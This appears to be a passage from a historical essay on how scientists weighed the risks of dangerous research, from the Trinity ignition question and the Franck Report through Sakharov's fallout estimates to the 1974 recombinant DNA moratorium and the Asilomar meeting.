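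Hans Bethe, another member of the group, told Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller later had Emil Konopinski work through the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. The calculation compares the energy that fusion adds to a mass of hot air with the energy the air loses, because the fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. The hot air loses energy as its fast-moving electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it.

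Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed a rate they thought far too high. Even then, the energy lost exceeded the energy gained at every temperature. The margin became thin only at around a hundred billion degrees, and heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb far bigger than any then planned.

When Konopinski and Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946, a year after the test, they thought it unreasonable to expect a nuclear reaction to spread through the air. But they could not exclude some more complicated way of burning, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The scientists who went ahead in 1945 therefore accepted a small risk that their theory had left something out. It is uncertain how closely their 1945 calculations matched the 1946 version. Bethe said he had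 no doubts, and that during the test he worried only that a component he had helped design would fail. James Conant, a senior scientific administrator, was less sure, and when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he briefly thought the air had caught fire. In 1979 two American physicists calculated that no explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans.

Many accounts say that Compton set a limit on the acceptable risk. The number comes from an interview he gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, and later writers disagree about what it was. Horgan reports that Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says he decided to proceed only if the chance was below three in a million, which is nine times as high and is a limit rather than an estimate. Bethe said that Buck had completely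 misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance whatever of ignition. The surviving calculation also gives a ratio of energies, not a probability, so it is hard to see how anyone got either figure. Neither is good evidence of what the project's leaders decided. If Compton did accept three in a million, he accepted an expected loss of about 7,000 lives in a world of 2.3 billion people, not counting anyone yet to be born.

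### The Franck Report and the scientific panel

Scientists could settle the question of ignition among themselves, but they could not decide how the bomb would be used. Most of the organised dissent came from Chicago, where the main technical work was finished and people had time to talk, while those at Los Alamos were racing to assemble the bombs. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientific administrators under the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, advised using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later a Chicago committee under the physicist James Franck, with Szilard among its members, finished a report that argued against such an attack.

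Franck and colleagues argued that the American monopoly could not last, because Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could repeat the American work within a few years. A larger stock of bombs would not protect the United States, since an enemy might destroy its cities in a surprise attack. Apart from an international agreement, the only defence they could think of was to scatter the country's industry and the populations of its big cities.

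The committee therefore considered an agreement essential, and thought that how the world first learned of the bomb might decide whether one was possible. It argued that other countries would be unlikely to trust a nation that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it on a city. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan then ignored an ultimatum, the United States might still use the bomb, provided the United Nations and the American public approved.

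The report also argued that if an agreement was unlikely, the United States should delay even a demonstration, because the arms race would start in earnest the morning after. Other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the longer they had to guess whether a bomb worked, the larger that head start would become. This argument for waiting did not depend on humanitarian concern or on trust in the Soviet Union. But it assumed that the project could keep its funding and its secrets without showing any results, and the committee admitted that this might not be possible.

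The Franck Report said much less about how to end the war. It doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist, but did not explain why a demonstration would do better. The proposed demonstration was meant to win over future partners in an agreement. Compton forwarded the report to Stimson with a covering note complaining that it left out considerations in favour of military use. Byers calls this complaint mistaken, and the report does weigh saving American lives against losing trust. Stimson may never have read the report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

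The Interim Committee's scientific panel (Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence) replied on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). It reported that the panel's colleagues were divided. Some wanted only a demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others wanted to use it to save American lives, and believed that doing so would improve the chances of preventing war in general. The panel was closer to the second view. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

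The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016) observes that the panel took the Japanese government as the audience for a demonstration, whereas the Chicago committee had meant the Allied nations. The panel had reason to doubt that a demonstration would make Japan surrender. But whether one could serve as a first step towards international control was a separate question, and the panel gave it only a sentence or two. The four men also said they had no special competence in political and military problems, though they had just given advice on one.

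They did share part of Franck's concern. They recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and inviting suggestions for cooperation. President Truman followed this advice only minimally. At the Potsdam conference in July, he told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but didn't mention that it was atomic.

### Szilard's petition and the Chicago poll

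Szilard had been trying to reach the president since March. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt on his behalf, but Roosevelt died in April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then saw James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's Secretary of State, who thought the bomb would make the Soviets easier to manage. Szilard turned next to a petition. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, dated 3 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures in Chicago.

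Szilard softened his petition on the atomic bomb to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard.

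Support extended beyond the signers of the Chicago petition. Gest, a chemist who had signed a petition at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee, found about 152 signatures in the archives for his study *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. There were 67 on the Chicago petition, 18 on another dated 13 July, and at least 67 on a separate Oak Ridge text, which asked for a demonstration before any unrestricted use. The signers did not all make the same request, but they all opposed a surprise attack.

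The army stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, saying it revealed that a bomb was nearly ready. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it, telling him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having agreed, but Gest cites a historian who found evidence that Teller had shared Oppenheimer's view at the time. Oppenheimer was then advising the government on how to use the bomb, so he can hardly have objected to scientists taking part in the decision.

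Colleagues pressed Szilard to send the petition through official channels. He gave it to Compton on 19 July, and Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who forwarded it to Groves on 25 July. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, where an assistant filed it, and Truman never saw it. An official memorandum of 1946 explained that the proper authorities had already settled the matter, that the scientists had been able to express their views through the panel, and that the president was abroad.

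The delay probably made little difference to the outcome. The order to drop the bombs went out on 25 July, and the next day the Allies at Potsdam published surrender terms, which Japan's prime minister dismissed. Truman could have claimed that this met the petition's main condition, although the terms left the emperor's future open and did not mention the bomb. Szilard had not expected to change the decision. He mainly wanted to put the scientists' moral objection on record, but the army kept the petition secret until 1958.

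While the petition was circulating, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to poll its scientists. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled.

| Choice offered | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender at minimum human cost" to American forces | 23 | 15% |
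| "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Hold "an experimental demonstration in this country" with Japanese representatives present, then offer a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Withhold the bomb from military use, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and "refrain from using them in this war" | 3 | 2% |

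Both sides later claimed that the poll supported them. Nichols added the top two rows and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb in a military setting. In 1960 a magazine added the second and third rows and reported that 72% wanted a demonstration first. Both totals include the largest group. Nobody can tell exactly what its members meant, because the ballot did not specify whether a "military demonstration" would fall on a city or on empty ground. Whatever they meant, only 15% of voters chose immediate use without conditions, and only 13% wanted to rule out military use in that war. Nichols was wrong to tell Groves that the poll and petitions generally supported the existing plan, which gave Japan no demonstration and no specific warning.

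Scientists who dissented also faced personal consequences. On 4 July Groves wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser seeking evidence against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence*, Groves, 1945). Officials later drew up lists that divided the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important", apparently to use against them. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), few of the signers worked on weapons after the war, because some could not get security clearance and others objected to the work.

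### Civilian control and the Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima the scientists could argue in public. In the autumn of 1945 groups at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and elsewhere joined to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. Members of the Chicago group founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The groups first campaigned against the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped to draft. It would have allowed serving military officers to run the atomic energy program and set heavy penalties for security breaches. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill at first, but many younger scientists went to Washington to lobby against it.

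The scientists largely won their campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave control to a commission of five civilians. This was the clearest success of the scientists' campaigns, on a question that Congress could decide openly and without any other country's consent. But the act also imposed strict secrecy on nuclear information and gave the armed forces a formal voice through a liaison committee. It transferred the weapons programme to the new commission without limiting the production of bombs.

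The scientists' larger aim was international control of atomic energy. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, and Churchill angrily refused. In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by a government committee whose leading scientific member was Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Under a ban on weapons alone, inspectors would have to prove that a country was secretly diverting material from a legal plant. Under the report's plan, no country could legally run such a plant, so finding one would prove a violation.

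Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June, added a requirement that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and it would not give up its veto. At the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

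*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of what writers on AI have drawn from nuclear history, reports several explanations for why the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the growing hostility between the two powers, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The order of the plan's steps supports their view, since the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs.

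The Chicago scientists had predicted that a surprise attack would ruin the chances of an agreement, while the panel thought that using the bomb might improve international prospects. The failure of the Baruch Plan counts against the panel's hope, but it doesn't prove that a demonstration would have worked. Stalin had started a bomb project in 1943, and his spies at Los Alamos had told him much about the American design before Hiroshima. The Chicago committee's technical forecast was more accurate than its critics expected. Groves had thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

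## The hydrogen bomb, fallout and Andrei Sakharov, 1949 to 1968

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 started an argument among American scientists over whether to build a much larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. It uses a fission bomb to heat heavy forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse and release energy. Edward Teller had worked on the idea since 1942 and now wanted a crash programme. Scientists debated the hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how to make one, whereas few had questioned the atomic bomb until it was almost ready. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Sakharov helped to design the weapon before he calculated the harm from testing it, and he continued designing weapons for another ten years after that calculation.

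### The advice of October 1949

The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of nine scientists and engineers who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, took up the question at the end of October in a meeting chaired by Oppenheimer. None of the eight members present supported an all-out effort to build the Super, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. They also recommended more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use, so they were not rejecting nuclear weapons altogether.

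The hydrogen bomb's explosive power alarmed the committee. Once a fission bomb can ignite the fuel, designers can keep enlarging the explosion by adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, until the weapon is too heavy to deliver. The committee expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, able to devastate hundreds of square miles. Nobody could use it on a military target without killing a vast number of civilians.

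Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed a majority annex saying that a super bomb "should never be produced". They doubted that American work would deter the Soviet Union from building one, and they thought the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to retaliate. In a minority annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they would have made American restraint depend on the Soviet response. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it, and they thought the pledge could work without inspectors because instruments would probably detect a test.

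The commissioners told the president that they could not settle the problem themselves, according to a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would try to build the bomb.

The Soviet Union had started work on a hydrogen bomb in 1948. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and continued its work. If he was right, the pledge would probably have failed, but the majority's argument about retaliation did not depend on Soviet restraint. Herbert York, who had directed the second American weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct.

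### How Bethe and Oppenheimer changed position

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that few of the leading scientists held one view of the hydrogen bomb throughout. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported it during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, supported work on it again by 1947, and opposed it again in October 1949.

Hans Bethe changed his mind several times in three years. In October 1949 Teller asked him to work on the hydrogen bomb. He was tempted but refused after talking with Victor Weisskopf about what the world would be like after a war with such weapons. In February 1950 he and eleven other physicists asked the government to promise never to use the bomb first. When the Korean War began that June he agreed to help, at first hoping to prove that the bomb was impossible. This was a reasonable hope because, by Bethe's account in *Testimony in the Matter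 of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, there was no clear technical programme when Truman decided to pursue the bomb, and new calculations soon undermined the optimism of 1949.

Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked likely to work, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses separate fusion fuel. Bethe spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos helping to develop it. He later said he had done so partly because someone else would have done the work if he hadn't, and partly because he had hoped to be a force for disarmament from inside. He added that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist. From 1958 he used his position to advise the government on a test ban.

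Oppenheimer explained his change of mind in 1954, at the hearing that led the Atomic Energy Commission to withdraw his security clearance. He said the 1949 plan was a tortured thing that made doubtful technical sense, so one could argue against having the bomb at all. The 1951 design, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", leaving only the military, political and human questions of what to do with it. He added that when scientists see something technically sweet, they go ahead and argue about its use only after they have succeeded.

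The remark fits badly with what Oppenheimer told the same board in closed session, though people often quote it as a confession that he let curiosity override his conscience. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), he insists that the committee objected because "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". If so, a better design should have strengthened the objection. One way to reconcile the two statements is that the Soviets could also reach a workable design, so American refusal could no longer keep the weapon from being built. Oppenheimer told the board that the United States could probably never have stopped the Soviets, and that this was clearer to him by 1954. But he was defending his loyalty and had reason to play down his earlier opposition. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints a cross-examination in which he first denied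 that this opposition had been unqualified, then conceded that the annex opposed the whole programme.

### Sakharov and the deaths of 1955

Sakharov joined the Soviet project in 1948, at 27, and contributed central ideas to the bombs it tested in 1953 and 1955. He worked on them willingly. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that Sakharov was convinced his country needed a deterrent against an American nuclear attack. Sakharov also believed that parity between the two powers would prevent war.

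Shortly before the 1953 test, a colleague of Sakharov's pointed out that radioactive fallout would reach people living far beyond the test site, which nobody had considered. The physicists used an American handbook to work out the likely fallout pattern, and the authorities moved thousands of people. One official told an anxious Sakharov that such operations usually killed twenty or thirty people.

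The test of November 1955 killed two people. Wellerstein (2014), in *Sakharov's turning point*, recounts that the air that day was warmer higher up than near the ground, which bent the shock wave back towards the earth. It collapsed a trench on a young soldier and a shelter on a two-year-old girl, who had stayed inside playing with blocks after the adults went out to look at the cloud. Sakharov thought a more experienced team would have postponed the test. He did not hold himself personally responsible, but he "could not escape a feeling of complicity".

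At the banquet that night, Sakharov proposed a toast, hoping that their devices would always explode over test sites and never over cities. A senior officer replied with an obscene joke, which meant that scientists should make the weapon and let others aim it. Sakharov already knew that this was the arrangement, but he wrote that the emotions of that evening "completely altered my thinking". This is his own account, written decades later, and Edward Geist, who has read the published Soviet documents, commented under Wellerstein's article that the memoirs are not always reliable. Sakharov did not leave the project after the banquet.

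### The 1958 calculation

According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, asked Sakharov in 1957 for an article denouncing the American "clean bomb", a fusion weapon that was supposed to leave little radioactive debris. The article suited Soviet propaganda, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, approved its publication. But the argument in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (Sakharov, 1958) applied equally to Soviet bombs.

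Any nuclear explosion in the air releases neutrons, and nitrogen in the air absorbs them and turns into carbon-14. This radioactive carbon has a half-life of more than 5,000 years and enters every living thing. Sakharov could not trace it through air, sea and food for thousands of years, so he used natural carbon-14, which cosmic rays produce at a steady rate, as a guide. He divided the natural decay rate in a gram of carbon, 0.25 per second, by the number of neutrons that cosmic rays produce worldwide each second, about 1.3 × 10^19. The result, 2 × 10^-20, is the number of decays that each new atom will eventually contribute to that gram. He assumed that carbon from bombs would behave the same way.

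| Quantity, for one megaton | Sakharov's working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons released | About the same for fission and fusion | 2.25 × 10^26 |
| Eventual decays in each gram of carbon | 2.25 × 10^26 × 2 × 10^-20 | 4.5 million |
| Dose per head of population, added up over thousands of years | Energy of those decays, with carbon as 18% of body weight | 0.00075 roentgens |
| Cases of hereditary disease | 30 billion people × 0.00075 × 1 in 10,000 | 2,200 |
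| Victims of carbon-14, including cancer and other harm | 2,200 × 3 | 6,600 |
| Victims including those of strontium and caesium | 6,600 × 1.5 | About 10,000 |

The risk of 1 in 10,000 per roentgen came from three estimates. About 2% of births involved hereditary disease, natural radiation caused about 5% of these cases, and a person received about 10 roentgens of natural radiation in a lifetime. Sakharov had less evidence for tripling the result. He relied on rates of leukaemia and early death among radiologists, and on guesses about damage to immunity and about mutations in viruses.

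Sakharov assumed that harm is proportional to dose, with no safe threshold, because a single ionisation can alter a gene. On this assumption, the number of victims depends only on the total dose to humanity, however many people share it and whenever they receive it. He put the total yield of all tests up to then at 50 megatons, which gave an estimate of about 500,000 victims. He thought the true number might already be a million.

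*The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) checks Sakharov's estimate against later figures from a United Nations committee and the US National Academies. Those figures imply between about 3,000 and 12,000 cancers per megaton from carbon-14, compared with Sakharov's estimate of 6,600 victims. The agreement is partly luck, because he assumed a population three times as large as the UN committee did but a lower risk of cancer. He also underestimated how much testing had taken place. Tests by the end of 1957 totalled about 95 megatons, which gives 950,000 victims at his rate of 10,000 per megaton. Not all of them would die, because he counted hereditary illness and about half of such cancers are fatal. He nevertheless wrote in his memoirs, as quoted by sakharov.space, that each megaton "costs the lives of 10,000 people".

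The assumption of no threshold is still standard in radiation protection. In 2023 Richardson and colleagues reported that cancer deaths among about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States rose with dose, even at low doses. Those doses were still far larger than anyone receives from bomb carbon in a lifetime. No study could detect any effect from doses as small as bomb carbon's, so some specialists continue to argue for a threshold. The hereditary part of Sakharov's estimate has less support. Researchers have not demonstrated inherited damage from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although animal experiments still suggest some risk.

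### Teller's reply

Teller thought the danger from fallout was negligible. He and the physicist Albert Latter argued this in a popular book in 1958, and that February he debated the issue on television with Linus Pauling, a chemist who was campaigning against the tests.

| | Sakharov | Teller and Latter |
|---|---|---|
| Main radioactive substances | Carbon-14, strontium-90, caesium-137 | Strontium-90, caesium-137 |
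| Harm in the estimate | Hereditary disease, all cancers, shortened life | Leukaemia and bone cancer |
| Period | About 8,000 years | About 30 years |
| Victims per megaton | 10,000 | 200, but possibly none or more than 1,000 |
| Victims of tests so far | 500,000 | Up to about 10,000 |

Most of the gap comes from what each side counted. Teller and Latter discussed hereditary harm separately and accepted that radiation probably caused some. But according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, they thought it plausible but unproven that harm was proportional to dose at low doses, and suggested that a little radiation might even be helpful. They pointed out that Denver, where cosmic rays are stronger, had less leukaemia and bone cancer than New Orleans or San Francisco. This was weak evidence, since the cities differ in many other ways, as they admitted. Teller repeated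 the suggestion that radiation might be helpful in a magazine in 1962, and Pauling, in *Comments on the article "The Fallout Scare"*, told Bethe that it was contrary to fact. On carbon-14, the chemist Willard Libby, another supporter of testing, dismissed the bombs' contribution as insignificant compared with the natural amount, according to EARTH Magazine's *Nuclear Fallout*.

Teller and Latter had a stronger case about the risk to any one person. Fallout exposed people's bones to about 0.003 roentgens a year, compared with 0.15 from natural sources, and the two men estimated that a lifetime of this exposure would shorten a person's life by a day or two. Sakharov's figures are compatible with this. His 330,000 victims of carbon-14 from past tests come to about forty a year in a world of 30 billion people, and nobody could ever identify them among the millions who fall ill from other causes.

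Sakharov thought this made the tests worse. No one could prove that radiation had caused a particular death, so people could do the harm without fear of punishment, and future generations could not defend themselves. He answered the comparison with cosmic rays by pointing out that the two world wars had added less than 10% to the century's deaths, and that this did not make war normal. Supporters of testing also compared fallout with car accidents. Sakharov replied that cars raise living standards and that accidents result from individual carelessness, for which somebody is legally responsible, whereas every test is certain to cause suffering.

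The two men also disagreed about what the tests achieved. *The Pauling-Teller Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that defenders of the tests believed they protected freedom and national security. Teller also hoped the tests would lead to cleaner weapons that would spare civilians in a war. If the tests made nuclear war less likely, they might have saved far more people than they harmed. Sakharov accepted deterrence too, but thought his country could maintain it with far fewer tests.

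### Objecting and designing, 1958 to 1968

Khrushchev announced a halt to Soviet tests in March 1958, but the Americans and British kept testing, and within months he ordered new tests. According to a page of Sakharov's memoirs reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), he went to Kurchatov that September with three proposals. The Soviet Union should not test for a year after Khrushchev's announcement, should redesign its new weapons so that it could deploy them untested, and should replace full tests with computer calculations and smaller experiments. Kurchatov broadly agreed and flew to the Crimea to persuade Khrushchev, who refused and reportedly never trusted him again. The tests went ahead, and Sakharov called them a great success technically.

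After both sides had paused testing, Khrushchev told a meeting in July 1961 that Soviet tests would resume. Sakharov was the only person there to object openly. Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Sakharov then obeyed the order and led the development of the largest bomb ever exploded, which released about 50 megatons on 30 October. By the figures in his own paper, the bomb's carbon-14 alone would harm some 330,000 people.

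The American Institute of Physics attributes Sakharov's obedience partly to his trust in Khrushchev, who had exposed Stalin's crimes and freed many prisoners. But Sakharov did more than obey. He recalls in his memoirs that he then proposed a giant nuclear torpedo for destroying enemy ports, and that he felt ashamed when an admiral was disgusted by the idea of such slaughter.

In 1962 Sakharov learned that the Soviet Union was about to test two very similar bombs. He knew on technical grounds that the second test was unnecessary, so this time he did not have to judge Khrushchev's foreign policy. He pleaded with officials and Khrushchev himself but failed to stop it. When the bomb exploded in September, he put his face down on his desk and wept. He concluded that "you can't sit on two chairs".

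His next attempt succeeded. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and talks on a complete test ban had stalled over how many inspections each side would allow. Sakharov urged his government to accept an American proposal to ban tests everywhere except underground, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty in Moscow in 1963. It is hard to say how much his advice mattered, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments and people around the world were protesting against fallout.

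The treaty greatly reduced fallout. The three countries had exploded 409 megatons in the atmosphere by the end of 1962, 264 of them in 1961 and 1962. They then stopped atmospheric testing, while France and China, which did not sign, added another 31 megatons by 1980. Underground testing continued, so the treaty did much less to slow the development of weapons.

Sakharov stayed at the weapons laboratory, partly because he believed his presence might be "decisively important" in some future crisis. The treaty gave him one reason to think so, although he had failed in 1958, 1961 and 1962. From the autumn of 1963 he also returned seriously to pure science.

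In July 1967 Sakharov wrote to the government in favour of an American proposal to halt work on missile defences. He thought such defences would make nuclear war more likely. He asked to publish an article on the subject, and officials refused. The following year he wrote *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence and Intellectual Freedom*, a long essay on the danger of nuclear war that called for freedom of thought and for socialism and capitalism to converge. He made no effort to hide it, and a secretary at the laboratory who typed it passed a copy to the security police. After the essay circulated underground and appeared in the *New York Times* in July 1968, the authorities barred him from the laboratory. They formally dismissed him in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet and American governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

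## The pause on recombinant DNA experiments and its relaxation, 1971 to 1982

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, and as far as anyone knows, every scientist did. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal to the physicists' attempt in 1939 to stop publishing on fission. The biologists had two advantages over the physicists: no war was approaching, and they could use mice to test some of the risks they feared. Biologists resumed the work in 1975 under strict rules, most of which the American government had relaxed by 1982.

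### The experiment that Berg put off

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist typically cuts out a piece of one organism's DNA with an enzyme and splices it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main chromosome. A bacterium that takes up the ring copies it each time it divides, so a single cell can produce billions of copies of the foreign gene. Biologists call this cloning a gene. They usually do it in *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which also lives in the human gut.

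In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus, to see whether the virus could carry them into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* and clone them. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and on 28 June one of her instructors, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object. Pollack feared that bacteria carrying cancer genes might escape, settle in people's guts and spread.

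There was little evidence on whether SV40 caused cancer in people. Millions had already received the virus by accident in polio vaccine, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells, and the available figures showed no change in cancer rates. But nobody had yet followed the recipients thoroughly. Exposure to bacteria that kept copying the virus's genes inside the gut would also differ from exposure through a dose of vaccine.

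Berg at first saw no real danger. Some scientists he asked felt there was a line nobody should cross until they knew more, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. (Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main American funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981.) By the end of 1971 Berg had decided not to put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. His laboratory still made the hybrid in a test tube, where it could not multiply, and published the method in 1972.

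Mertz went further and abandoned gene cloning altogether. She was worried about the genetic engineering of people as well as about cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows how much she gave up. In 1972 she and a colleague found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on any DNA it cuts, so pieces from unrelated organisms join easily. She used it to make SV40 hybrids that could probably have multiplied in bacteria. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried to grow them that way, she answered that she had sterilised them instead.

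Others soon took the step that Mertz and Berg had declined to take. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used EcoRI to clone bacterial genes. They then cloned frog DNA with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, who did not tell Berg until it was done. This roughly fits the replaceability argument, but the new experiments were safer than the one Mertz had abandoned. Morrow had seen her abandon it, and he chose a frog gene partly because it was unlikely to alarm anyone. Berg's laboratory lost the credit for the first cloning, but his decision probably helped to keep tumour viruses out of those early experiments.

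### The call for a moratorium

In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss the hazards of tumour viruses. They found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in humans. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths among researchers might be acceptable if the work brought cancer under control. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, rejected this because people who had nothing to do with the work might also die. After the meeting Berg had his staff's blood tested. Nobody was ill, but everyone had antibodies to SV40, so the virus had been getting past ordinary laboratory precautions.

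That June, Boyer described the EcoRI method at a conference in New Hampshire. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of its dangers, and after about half an hour the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, which appeared in *Science* in September, they warned that hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" might result. The academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

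By then, Berg recalled in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists were telephoning him to ask for materials for "some kind of horror experiment". When he asked about the risks, he found that the callers had not considered them. Once almost any laboratory could do the work, a single one that misjudged the risks could go ahead even if the others held back, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

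Berg's committee met for a day in April 1974, and its letter appeared in July as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The eleven signers included Watson, Cohen and Boyer. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1 was making new self-copying plasmids that might bring antibiotic resistance or toxin production to bacterial strains without these traits. It also included new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature.
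- Type 2 was joining all or part of the DNA of cancer-causing or other animal viruses to self-copying DNA, such as plasmids or the DNA of other viruses.

The signers asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" plans to put animal DNA into bacteria, so Morrow's frog experiment would still have been allowed. The pause would last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and might be postponing worthwhile science. They asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting to be held early in 1975.

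*Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both state that everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this claim rests on what scientists in a small field knew about one another. Some scientists certainly gave up work they had wanted to do. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped a Type 1 experiment he had begun and urged wider restrictions. France's state research agency imposed a similar pause when it reviewed grants. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, was angry, partly because *Nature* had dropped a word from the letter, which made it seem to ban research he had been doing for years.

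### The Asilomar meeting and its rule

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, with 16 journalists watching. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by saying it would not discuss military uses or the genetic engineering of people.

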